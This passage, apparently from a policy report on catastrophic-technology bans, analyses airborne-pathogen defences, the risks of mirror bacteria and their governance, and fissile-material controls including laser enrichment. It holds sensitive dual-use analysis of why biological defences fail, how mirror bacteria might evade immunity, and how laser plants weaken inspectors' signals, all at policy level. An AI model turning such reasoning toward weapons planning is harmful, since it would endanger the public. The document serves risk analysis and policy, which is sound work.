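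### Medicines after an attack

People can't live behind masks and filters forever, so most disasters would end with a vaccine or a drug. The Covid-19 vaccines took almost a year, and an international campaign aims to cut that to 100 days. Snyder-Beattie notes that the omicron variant infected about 80% of China's people within six weeks, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late unless something slowed the spread.

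An attacker could also choose a pathogen that resists treatment. Australian researchers accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, and after 40 years of work there is still no vaccine for HIV. Medicines are also expensive compared with attacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine for its population. Snyder-Beattie estimates that releasing such a disease might cost a thousandth to a ten-thousandth as much.

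He is more hopeful about the long run. Anything that copies itself has to take in molecules and process them with delicate machinery, and there should always be some molecule that jams it. Defenders also move second, so they can study the pathogen and design ten drugs against it while it changes only slowly. He calls this the "wrench hypothesis" and admits that it is speculative. No existing AI system can design, test and help mass-produce such drugs within days, but one that could would make the rest of the plan much less important.

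The United States recently cut funding for research on mRNA, the technology behind the quickest Covid-19 vaccines. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), whose author co-founded a group that promotes mRNA medicines, urges Congress to restore the money. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medicines.

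### Whether the defences could stop measles

An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how far defences could lower that number. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it threefold, because they would quarantine at once. A mild boost to the immune defences of the lungs and airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, "even measles".

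In a population with no immunity, one case of measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would reduce that to between 0.67 and 1, which is just enough to stop the spread. A tenfold cut would leave between 1.2 and 1.8, and measles would keep spreading. Buterin's claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and his three factors are guesses. He does think much larger cuts are possible in principle.

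The factors can be multiplied only if each measure works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. Measures that prevent the same infections achieve less together. Suppose someone with measles would normally infect 15 people, 12 in public buildings and 3 at home. If clean air in public buildings cut the 12 to 0.75, a total of 3.75 infections would remain, a fourfold cut. If quarantine at home instead cut the 12 to 2, a total of 5 would remain, a threefold cut. With both measures, the 3 infections at home would still happen, plus about 0.1 elsewhere, so the combined cut would be less than fivefold instead of twelvefold. Boosted immunity would bring the total down to about two infections per case, and the outbreak would still grow. People could solve this particular problem by cleaning the air at home too, or by isolating away from their families.

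Partial adoption also weakens a measure more than one might expect. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor f where people use it, and covers a share c of all transmission, it cuts overall transmission by a factor of 1 / (1 − c + c/f). The table applies this formula to Buterin's figures, assuming that the gaps in each measure are independent and evenly spread.

| Share of transmission covered | Cut from cleaner air | Cut from quarantine | Cut from immunity | Combined cut | New infections per measles case |
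|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.7–1.0 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 14 | 0.9–1.3 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.1–1.6 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7 | 1.6–2.5 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 4.2–6.3 |

At 90% coverage the defences no longer stop measles, and at 80% they lose more than half their combined effect. Real gaps in coverage would probably do more harm than the table implies, because they cluster. If the people without clean air, tests or boosted immunity mostly live near one another, the disease can spread among them almost as fast as if there were no defences. But few diseases are as contagious as measles. The original strain of Covid-19 infected about three people per case, and 60% coverage would be enough to stop it.

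Even an outbreak that is dying out does harm. If each case infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial case leads to 1 / (1 − R) cases in all, which is about 6 when R is 0.83 and 20 when it is 0.95. An attacker who directly infected 10,000 people would therefore cause about 60,000 cases at the lower R and 200,000 at the higher. Both totals are far below civilizational devastation, but defenders would want to keep R comfortably below 1, and stored respirators could help them do so.

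### Slow installation and uneven protection

Buterin expects advanced AI to make installation fast, but Snyder-Beattie worries that AI speeds up design much more than manufacturing. If so, attackers using AI might produce weapons before defenders using a smarter AI could produce enough masks, which is a reason to buy simple equipment early.

In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Patel criticise the American system for developing countermeasures for tying some of its resources mainly to drugs and vaccines. Research on alternatives to these is at an early stage. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) was still identifying which physical measures might be worth preparing.

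Poor countries would have the most trouble putting these defences in place. A $10 mask is affordable almost anywhere with some foreign help, but fans and lamps need reliable electricity. Rich countries have selfish reasons to help, because their vaccine factories rely on workers abroad who may be dead or hiding from the disease. Some Covid-19 vaccines needed over 200 components from many countries.

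Uneven protection could encourage an attack. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that has stockpiled contagious weapons but doesn't use them for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. When its neighbour builds a wall for other reasons, that risk falls and the weapons become usable. Good filters and masks could have the same effect if only the attacker had them, because they would reduce the risk to its own people from a plague released elsewhere.

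Compliance is the other familiar problem. During Covid-19, many people wore masks below their noses. Snyder-Beattie thinks the disease, though it killed millions, wasn't deadly enough to make everyone careful, and he expects people to try much harder when infection means death. That is reasonable once people are dying, but during a long silent phase they would have no reason to take precautions. Only equipment that works without their cooperation, such as filters and lamps, would protect them then.

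Buterin also says his case depends on local control of defences, computers that a hostile AI cannot hack, and a public that still wants to defend itself. An enforcer would violate the first condition if its own AI ran the filters and sensors in every city, so it should leave them under local control.

### Crops and contamination outdoors

Masks and filters don't protect crops. Snyder-Beattie asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst time of year and that none could ever grow again. The United States would have about 18 months of food, much of it meant for animals. After that, it could feed its population for about 500 years on bacteria grown on natural gas. This would use 15% of its gas production and require new factories costing around $500 billion. Companies already make fish food this way.

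The result is encouraging for Americans, at least in theory, but many European countries have only about six months of food, and few countries have as much gas as the United States. Real crop diseases would probably leave much more time. Still, a defence designed to stop people from breathing in pathogens is no reason to relax a ban on weapons aimed at agriculture.

Pathogens that survive in soil or dust are even harder to defend against. Buterin's calculation counts infections passed from person to person, so it is of little use for diseases that people catch from the ground or the wind. Quarantining the sick would not remove the source. Masks would give a protection factor of about 100 instead of 10,000, because the source can't be masked. People would need clean buildings permanently, and some would still have to go outside for food, water and repairs. Buterin's estimate excludes mirror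 bacteria, the worst candidate of this kind.

### Why attackers are ahead for now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues for the view that biology currently favours attackers. Turner (2025) summarizes the study's reasons in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Pathogens spread faster than anyone can make vaccines, and attacks cost much less than protection. Defenders have to prepare for over 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, while an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also fail repeatedly, but a single failure by defenders could be catastrophic. AI could erode defenders' only advantage, which is better access to money, tools and knowledge.

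Most of this describes a defence that depends on vaccines. An air filter is already running when a pathogen arrives, and it works on all 1,500 pathogens to the extent that they spread through the air. If such defences keep each case from causing another, one release would not start a pandemic, so defenders can survive a failure. Protection would still cost far more than an attack, but the world can afford 50 cents a person a year. The study is therefore strong evidence about a world with few of these defences, but much weaker evidence about one that has installed them everywhere. The study also supports investing in tools that work against many pathogens at once.

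That more hopeful world is still hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that many measures to make societies more resilient to AI-related harms are at an early stage, and that there is little evidence about how well such measures would work.

### Which bans could end

Good enough defences would remove the need for a worldwide ban on research that makes airborne human pathogens more contagious or deadly. If a leak could cause only a limited outbreak, national regulators could supervise this research as they do other dangerous industries, and scientists could learn what they can from it about natural diseases. The ban should still apply to pathogens that spread by routes the defences do not cover, such as insects, or that survive for a long time outdoors.

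Screening synthetic DNA would become less urgent, but it is cheap and covers pathogens that clean air cannot stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists worldwide screening among its priorities, as a way to give defenders an advantage.

The ban on biological weapons work should be permanent. It gives up nothing of value, and defences may make these weapons more tempting to some states until everyone has the same protection. Better protection could still discourage other attackers, because an attack is less attractive if it is likely to fail. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) base a strategy for the United States on this principle.

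Before lifting the research ban, an enforcer should ask for evidence from real outbreaks. Measles would be a much better test than seasonal flu, which a small cut in transmission would stop because each case infects only one or two people. If measles repeatedly reached communities that refuse vaccination and died out after a handful of cases, the defences would be cutting transmission about as much as Buterin hopes. This would have to happen in poor countries too. Essential workers everywhere should also be able to get a respirator within a day, which is Snyder-Beattie's target, and detection should be able to catch a disease with no early symptoms.

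The enforcer would also have to be ready to reinstate the ban, because defences weaken as filters clog, stockpiles expire and governments lose interest. According to a policy report on The Republic of Agora (2026), American preparedness for biological threats has declined only a few years after a pandemic that killed over a million Americans.

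## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and doing so would require solving many hard problems. Dozens of scientists, including some who had hoped to build one, have already asked for a ban. They fear that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and could also live in soil and water, where air filters would not reach them.

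### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Both forms contain the same atoms with the same connections, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things almost always use just one form of each molecule, with right-handed sugars in their DNA and left-handed amino acids in their proteins.

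The choice of handedness seems to be arbitrary. Cooper and Sweere (2026) explain in *Microbial Primer* that a mirror protein would work as well as the natural one if the molecules it worked on were mirrored too. A mirror bacterium would grow much like any other in a flask of suitable nutrients. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution moves in small steps and all of a cell's molecules would have to be reversed at once.

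Immune cells, predators and viruses mostly recognize bacteria through molecules that have to fit together. The molecules of mirror bacteria would have the opposite handedness, so they generally would not fit.

### Why natural defences might fail

The human immune system's innate defences react first, to molecules that are common on bacteria, and then activate the adaptive defences, which make antibodies against the specific bacterium. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to trigger few of the innate defences, since nearly all the molecules that trigger them are handed and would be reversed in mirror bacteria. Antibodies could in principle bind to a mirror bacterium, but the body might never make enough of them. To start a strong antibody response, immune cells usually have to cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, and their enzymes cut mirror proteins badly.

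Some people are born with a fault in one part of this system. Two such disorders cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria would evade more of the system than either fault disables. Ordinary germs' toxins and other means of causing harm would probably not work in mirror form, but mirror bacteria might not need them. Bacteria often enter through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy body clears them, but if it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they could kill by multiplying.

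In the wild, bacteria die most often from infection by viruses called phages, which could not infect mirror bacteria. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but be unable to digest them. However, much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, so they would have to live mainly on nutrients that have no handedness and would probably grow slowly.

Mirror bacteria would spread wherever they divided faster than they died. To use invented figures, suppose an ordinary soil bacterium divides about once a day and dies at the same rate, so its numbers stay level. A mirror version might divide a quarter as often. If phages and predators cause 90% of ordinary deaths and cannot harm the mirror version, its death rate is a tenth of the ordinary rate, and its numbers double about every five days. If they cause only half of ordinary deaths, the mirror version still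 dies twice as often as it divides, so it dies out. The real figures would vary from place to place, but mirror bacteria would need only some favourable places, because animals, travellers and ocean currents could carry them from one to the next.

Plants and animals also use handed molecules to recognize bacteria, although scientists know less about their immune systems than about ours. Infected wildlife could carry mirror bacteria to new places, and contaminated soil could keep reinfecting crops and livestock. A 300-page technical report released in December 2024 warned that mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction", as McCarty and Moorhouse recount in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Mirror bacteria could also displace the microbes that recycle nutrients in soil and water. A country could therefore lose its harvests even if it protected all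 its people from infection.

### The scientists' warning

As early as 1992, a group writing in the journal *Science* warned that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life", according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Others saw this separation from normal life as a safety feature. Lean, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis once proposed mirror life as a self-contained system for experiments and industry that would not affect the rest of nature.

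Church later signed the warning that ended most of this enthusiasm. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* alongside the technical report. Its 38 signatories worked in nine countries and included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They were experts in immunology, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology, and most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks.

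Adamala and colleagues conclude that they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Even one with fewer host species could do irreversible harm. They argue that nobody should create mirror life, and no funder should support attempts to, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

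They apply this even to organisms with built-in safeguards. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, or someone might make a mistake. Accidents also happen in sealed laboratories. Cooper and Sweere cite a survey that found roughly 70 cases of human-caused exposure to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental. The true number is probably higher.

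Shulman put the accident rate in the most secure laboratories at one per several hundred worker-years. At one accident every 300 worker-years, 100 people working with mirror bacteria would average one accident every three years. If one accident in 100 released a strain that could survive outdoors, the chance of a release within a century would be 28%. People accept such odds with ordinary pathogens because those outbreaks end, but an outbreak of mirror bacteria might be impossible to end.

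Better laboratories would not prevent misuse. Once somebody had made a safe mirror bacterium, an unsafe one would be much easier to make than the first. Adamala and colleagues therefore distinguish safety from security, because good design might make a mirror bacterium safe but could not protect against negligent or malicious people.

### How institutions have responded

In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in California, two of the *Science* signatories reported in Think Global Health. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (Fady and Ciccone, 2026) reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee and Germany's biological safety commission have also publicly opposed creating it.

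The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) accepts that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offers few benefits, but it does not propose a ban of its own. It quotes the scientists' call not to create mirror life and refers governments to WHO's general framework for risky research. *Mirror Life*, a brief published on 9 March by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for "red lines" and suggests a dedicated global forum to define them well before anyone can build such an organism.

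The research organization RAND has gone furthest in planning how to prevent the creation of mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot wait until a first organism exists to regulate, because containment might fail at that point. They want the United States to work with rivals, especially China, and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects that others are pursuing it. None of these documents is binding. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, noted in July that governments had not yet set out any policy on the subject.

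Forecasts of when mirror life could be created vary widely. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. A British expert roundtable in 2025 found some agreement that it was at least decades away, and a leading researcher at a Japanese meeting doubted that even 100 years would be enough. If these forecasts assume that research continues at its usual pace, AI could make mirror life possible much sooner. A tenfold acceleration of the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would shorten RAND's estimate to one to three years, although slow laboratory work would probably lengthen that.

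### Whether mirror bacteria would survive in the wild

Some of the best-informed doubts come from Japan, where many researchers work on artificial cells. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports on two symposia there. At the first, most participants saw no problem with creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells kept in a laboratory. Fujiwara and colleagues admit that these views may reflect who attended, since many participants had a professional interest in the research.

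Chikara Furusawa, who studies the evolution of microbes, told the second symposium that the global threat might be relatively low. Mirror bacteria could not pick up genes from natural bacteria, and bacteria rarely make large evolutionary jumps without acquiring genes from others. A strain that could not make some essential nutrient would probably die out before it evolved the ability.

That is a good reason to think a weakened strain would die, but it is less reassuring about a mirror copy of a hardy bacterium that could already make what it needed. Cooper and Sweere also note that a few natural bacteria can already live on a sugar of the wrong handedness, so mirror bacteria might evolve a similar ability. They concede that the many unfamiliar substances in soil and water might poison mirror cells, though the limited evidence suggests this happens only at concentrations higher than those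 in nature.

Even if a single escaped mirror organism would have almost no chance of surviving, as a theoretical physicist at the first symposium guessed, an escape would rarely involve only one cell. A drop of dense bacterial culture contains about 50 million. If each cell independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of founding a lasting population, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − e^(−5), or over 99%. But the cells' chances might not be independent, because if the outdoors lacked something they all needed, all of them would die.

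Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, raise the possibility that some of the roughly 99% of microbes that biologists cannot grow in the laboratory are unrecognized mirror life. If so, the living world already copes with it and the danger is smaller than it seems. They have no evidence for this and do not rely on it, but a search would be worthwhile because finding mirror life would provide evidence about the risk.

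### Whether the immune system is helpless

Nobody has tested an immune system against a mirror bacterium. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) reports that experts at the British roundtable thought its mirrored molecules could hide it from immune cells but could also stop it from invading or poisoning the host's cells. They did not know which effect would matter more.

Anthrax bacteria are a useful natural comparison because their outer coat contains right-handed amino acids. Researchers have made a vaccine from this material that caused mice to produce antibodies. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that mammals are "not completely defenseless", but they would not want to rely only on the part of the immune system that produced these antibodies. The researchers also attached the mirror material to an ordinary protein to help trigger an immune response, and a mirror bacterium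 in the wild would not carry such a protein.

Some participants in Japan wanted experiments on how mirror and natural biology actually interact before any ban. Scientists can do many of these without building a mirror bacterium. They can expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules, or test how well natural bacteria grow on mirror nutrients. By symmetry, the second test suggests how well mirror bacteria would grow on natural nutrients. Such experiments could show that the warning is exaggerated, but not how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a forest, and the only direct test of that is too dangerous to run.

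### Whether antibiotics would work

A few dissenting experts think existing antibiotics would be enough against mirror bacteria. To test this safely, Fady and Ciccone ran computer simulations of five antibiotics. They made mirror images of the bacterial proteins that these drugs attack, placed each drug in its usual position, and checked whether it stayed there for 100 simulated nanoseconds.

Amoxicillin drifted out of the mirror protein within 60 nanoseconds, and a related drug did so within 10. A third drug stayed inside but too far from the spot where it has to form a chemical bond. The other two stayed in place and might still have blocked their targets, although one might have had trouble getting in. Fady and Ciccone summarize this as a failure of most antibiotics. That is fair for three of the five drugs, but the results are weak evidence for a general claim. They ran as few as two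 simulations per case, their method cannot represent the bonds that some of these drugs form, and an isolated protein is much simpler than a living cell.

One of the two drugs that stayed in place was a sulphonamide, and Cooper and Sweere also expect sulphonamides and one other class to remain potent against mirror bacteria. Doctors would therefore probably have something to prescribe. But antibiotics normally work alongside the immune system, and infections can kill patients whose immunity has failed even when they receive good drugs. If mirror bacteria evaded immunity, everyone would be in that position, and incomplete treatment would encourage resistance.

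### Whether the warning advertises the idea

Public warnings about mirror life could attract the people they are meant to deter. Kalra and colleagues write that someone might pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the risks, or imagine that it would make a controllable weapon. Strong warnings could reinforce the last belief, and Kalra and colleagues advise the United States to avoid statements that might start a competition. At the first Japanese symposium, the artist Ai Hasegawa pointed out that AI development intensified after a 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause.

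Secrecy is not a realistic alternative. The materials and skills are spread around the world, the 1992 warning is in any university library, and researchers who had not heard of the danger might create mirror bacteria by accident. Parker and colleagues want governments to explain the risk openly and with careful analogies. Publicizing the danger seems so far to have discouraged more work than it has inspired. In about spring 2025, the two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create mirror life in the long term. That September, however, the biochemist Yoshihiro Shimizu told the first Japanese symposium that he had considered it one of the goals of his field, and that the work should go ahead if containment could guarantee safety.

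### Where to draw the line

Almost everyone in the debate wants to keep individual mirror molecules legal. The body breaks them down slowly, so they could be used in longer-lasting drugs, and mirror DNA could store data for a very long time. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, so a spill would not grow. Imperiale and Casadevall apply a three-part test that they first devised for research on dangerous viruses, and find that most mirror molecules pass but mirror organisms fail. The criteria are whether the work meets an important need, whether suitable experts have weighed it, and whether people can minimize its risks.

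It is harder to decide which intermediate steps toward mirror bacteria to ban. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, since these have little use except to build an organism. The British roundtable suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA, which would spare most medical research but affect the use of long strands for data storage.

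Mirror ribosomes are more contentious. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins, and natural ones cannot make mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could manufacture medicines that chemists cannot yet produce in bulk, but it would also be a major part of a mirror cell. WHO reports that some scientists regard mirror ribosomes as a red line. Participants in Japan instead hoped for a cell-free mirror system that would deliver most of the benefits and leave no reason to create a mirror organism. When they discussed red lines, most researchers objected to any that might include their own work.

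A factory that makes mirror proteins without living cells would remove the best commercial motive for making mirror bacteria, but it would also bring the world closer to being able to make them. An enforcer could temporarily ban mirror ribosomes, then license them at a few inspected sites if chemists had found no other way to make valuable drugs.

Rigouts and Becker (2026) warn in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* that a company could escape regulation by arguing that mirror bacteria are not legally "alive". A ban worded to cover anything mirrored that can copy itself would avoid this argument. It should include the fragile artificial cells that many in Japan would permit, because even Daisuke Kiga, who proposed allowing them, acknowledged that somebody might upgrade them.

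### How mirror bacteria score on the five questions

Mirror bacteria could do at least as much harm as any engineered human pathogen. One successful release could be enough to cause that harm, and the loss of crops alone might pass Bostrom's threshold. The probability of such harm is much less certain. But even if there is only a one in ten chance that mirror bacteria could kill 1.2 billion people, releasing them would kill 120 million people on average.

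Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet. The cost would fall as the science advanced, and the number of people able to make them could jump after the first success, when others had a method to copy. The usual estimates of m, the share of able people who would try in a given year, are too low here because they include only people who want to cause mass death. A well-meaning scientist could create mirror bacteria out of curiosity or to make medicines. They are therefore partly a Type-0 vulnerability, in which nobody intends any harm, and deterrence and screening for violent motives would miss many of the people involved.

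The masks, clean buildings, early detection and medicines that Snyder-Beattie proposes might keep many people alive, and greenhouses could protect some crops. But these defences would not save the rest of nature, and poor countries would probably suffer most. The British roundtable found that current disease surveillance would miss mirror life. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, a paper from October 2026, proposes an optical test for it.

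Scientists might try to control mirror bacteria outdoors with mirror phages or engineered predators. But Cooper and Sweere explain that a predator that eats only one kind of prey usually cannot wipe it out across a large, well-mixed population, because the predators starve when the prey becomes scarce. They might eliminate the bacteria in some places, but the bacteria could then return from neighboring areas. Advanced AI might eventually find a better method, but it would have to work in every ocean and forest, and on descendants of the original strain that had evolved in different directions, so a drafter should not count on it.

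A ban on mirror bacteria would be easier to police than a ban on biological weapons work, because an inspector who finds a complete mirror genome does not have to prove intent. Making the bacteria would require mirror building blocks that few laboratories buy, and Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring those purchases. Monitoring could become less effective if automated laboratories were able to make everything they needed. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs, so the enforcer should control the supplies from the start.

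The world would lose little from a ban on mirror bacteria. They might be the cheapest way to make some mirror medicines, and people could die waiting for those medicines if chemists never found another way to make them. Biologists would also lose a remarkable experiment on the nature of life. Aoki warned the Japanese symposia that people can easily imagine a technology's risks but learn its benefits only as they develop it. That would be a strong objection to banning all mirror chemistry, but it is a weak objection to banning only the bacteria, because mirror molecules would stay legal and researchers could keep exploring their uses.

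Self-replicating mirror organisms belong on the permanent list, together with complete mirror genomes and protein sets. Molecular experiments support the mechanism of harm, a mistake might be impossible to reverse, and the ban would cover very little that anyone needs. Hanson's warning about speculative dangers does apply more to mirror bacteria than to contagious viruses, which have already killed millions. But an enforcer should reconsider the ban only if indirect experiments repeatedly showed that immune systems and natural predators could cope with mirror bacteria, or if somebody found mirror life already living harmlessly on Earth.

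## Nuclear explosives and radiological devices

An enforcer could ban mirror bacteria before anyone makes them, but nuclear weapons have already existed for about eighty years. Lists of dangerous technologies often put three different nuclear problems under a single entry. Small groups or new states might find a cheap way to build a nuclear explosive. The existing nuclear powers might build far more weapons, or come to believe they could win a war by striking first. Someone might also use a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

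### Why expertise is not enough to build a bomb

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb takes about 90%. Enriching uranium to that level has always required an industrial plant and a government to pay for it. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons and no terrorist group known to have had one.

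An AI system could teach a group the physics and help it plan, but the group would still need the material. If a group had a 10% chance of managing everything else and a one-in-a-million chance of getting the material, its overall chance would be one in 10 million. Perfect advice on everything else would raise that to one in a million, which is still negligible. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, conclude in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI does not yet seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival. They warn that this may reflect only the current state of the technology.

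Fissile material is also a good chokepoint because inspectors can weigh, seal and count it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, does this at declared sites worldwide. But this works only while inspectors have access. Before American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. A year later the agency still could not say what had happened to it, because Iran was refusing access to the damaged sites, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. Former officials quoted in RFE/RL's *The IAEA Faces a New Nuclear Puzzle Inside Iran* (2026) expect restoring "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where the material has been, to be one of the hardest tasks.

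Even an enforcer that could enter any site should be slow to bomb a suspicious plant, because an attack can leave inspectors knowing less about the material than before.

### Whether lasers could remove the chokepoint

Bostrom's main example of a technology that could weaken this chokepoint is laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with lasers instead of centrifuges. He cites the nuclear policy scholar R. Scott Kemp. Ploughshares' *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation* (2012) quotes Kemp's warning that year that an American licence for a laser plant would bring "a watershed moment for nuclear proliferation". Kemp expected sensitive information to leak and more states to become interested. The American Physical Society had already petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require a proliferation assessment from anyone seeking a licence for new enrichment technology.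 Arms Control Association's *NRC Nixes Bid for Proliferation Reviews* reports that the commission refused in 2013.

The NRC issued the licence in 2012, but nobody built the plant. Low uranium prices stalled the project, according to *SILEX*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS named after the laser process. The company, Global Laser Enrichment, gave up the licence in 2021 during a change of ownership, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)*.

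The project has since revived. At the end of November 2026 the NRC licensed the same company to build and run a laser enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, as World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports. The plant would recover usable uranium from old government stockpiles and could supply up to 6 million units of enrichment a year. American reactors use about 13 million units a year and American plants produce about 4.8 million, according to NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*. Work on the site has begun, but the company has not made a final investment decision. It hopes to begin commercial operation by 2030.

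This slow progress suggests that laser enrichment is hard. Richard Lester, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued this in Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing*, and what has happened since supports his view. But a secret weapons programme could use a laser process that works but is too expensive to compete commercially with centrifuges. The company completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025, so the technology is closer to use than it was when Kemp wrote.

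At least one state has already tried laser enrichment in secret. According to New Paradigms Forum's *From Rags to Enriches*, Iran admitted to such experiments in 2003, after outsiders had exposed its hidden centrifuge programme, and the work turned out to be more advanced than Iran first said. Inspectors learned of the experiments only because they had come to investigate something else.

NTI cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant able to supply at least one weapon a year could be smaller than a basketball court, and contrasts this with commercial centrifuge plants, which often cover tens of thousands of square metres. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a centrifuge plant built to supply one weapon a year would also be far smaller than a commercial one. Still, several signs that inspectors rely on would be weaker. A laser plant could look like an ordinary warehouse in satellite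 pictures and use less electricity. Its lasers have many uses in medicine and manufacturing, so a suspicious purchase would be harder to recognize.

Inspectors would still have some evidence, because the process starts from the same uranium compound that centrifuge plants use, and the IAEA already monitors its supply. CSIS recommends environmental sampling suited to laser plants, closer attention to purchases and special training for inspectors. NTI suggests requiring states to declare more of their laser work. The training is overdue. In about 2013, The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* reported that the agency was already short of staff who understood the technology. At that time the United States also kept Global Laser Enrichment's development work off the list of sites open to IAEA safeguards.

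CSIS considers the barriers "prohibitive" for terrorists and worries mainly about technically capable states. If that is right, the first danger from laser enrichment would be more nuclear powers. Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, and 30 would make 435. Most pairs have no quarrel, but there would probably be more dangerous rivalries, and more places to steal material from.

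### Cheap automated industry

Cheap manufacturing could weaken the chokepoint even if laser enrichment never does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. They think industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months. Suppose a secret enrichment programme costs $10 billion today. If automation cut the cost a thousandfold, to $10 million, many thousands of organizations and rich individuals could afford one.

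Lone attackers might still not devastate civilization. The highest rate in the earlier table is one nuclear explosion a year. Even if ruining 100 cities were enough to cross Bostrom's threshold, it would take a century at that rate, and 4,000 years at the table's lower estimate of motives. These figures don't account for copycat attacks, or for the possibility that a government would blame a rival state for an explosion and retaliate.

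Cheap industry would also help the enforcer. The enforcer could afford instruments at every uranium mine and processing plant, and it could require the AI systems that run automated factories to refuse this kind of work. But a drafter should not assume that fissile material will stay scarce just because it has been scarce since 1945.

### A rule for fissile material

Cheap nuclear explosives score lower for harm than a contagious pathogen, since each one destroys at most a city. Very few groups could build one today, though lasers or automation could change that. Defences would prevent little of the harm. A ban scores well on the last two of the five questions because the enforcer can police bomb material, which inspectors can count, and the world can keep nuclear power and nuclear medicine without letting anyone hold that material privately.

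The enforcer should therefore permanently ban the production or possession of weapons-usable material outside sites it inspects. Governments discussed international control of such material as early as 1946, and an enforcer would at least have the power to impose it.

Laser enrichment is a closer call. Bostrom mentions slightly cheaper energy as a benefit, and CSIS and NTI add a more secure fuel supply and the recovery of uranium from waste. CSIS wants governments to regulate the technology instead of stopping it. Security of supply would matter less under a global enforcer, which could forbid countries to cut off one another's fuel, and centrifuges can meet most of the demand for enriched uranium. But laser enrichment already works at large scale, and engineers would still know how to do it after a ban. The best rule is probably to allow it at a few permanently inspected plants and forbid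 it everywhere else.

### How many weapons states could build

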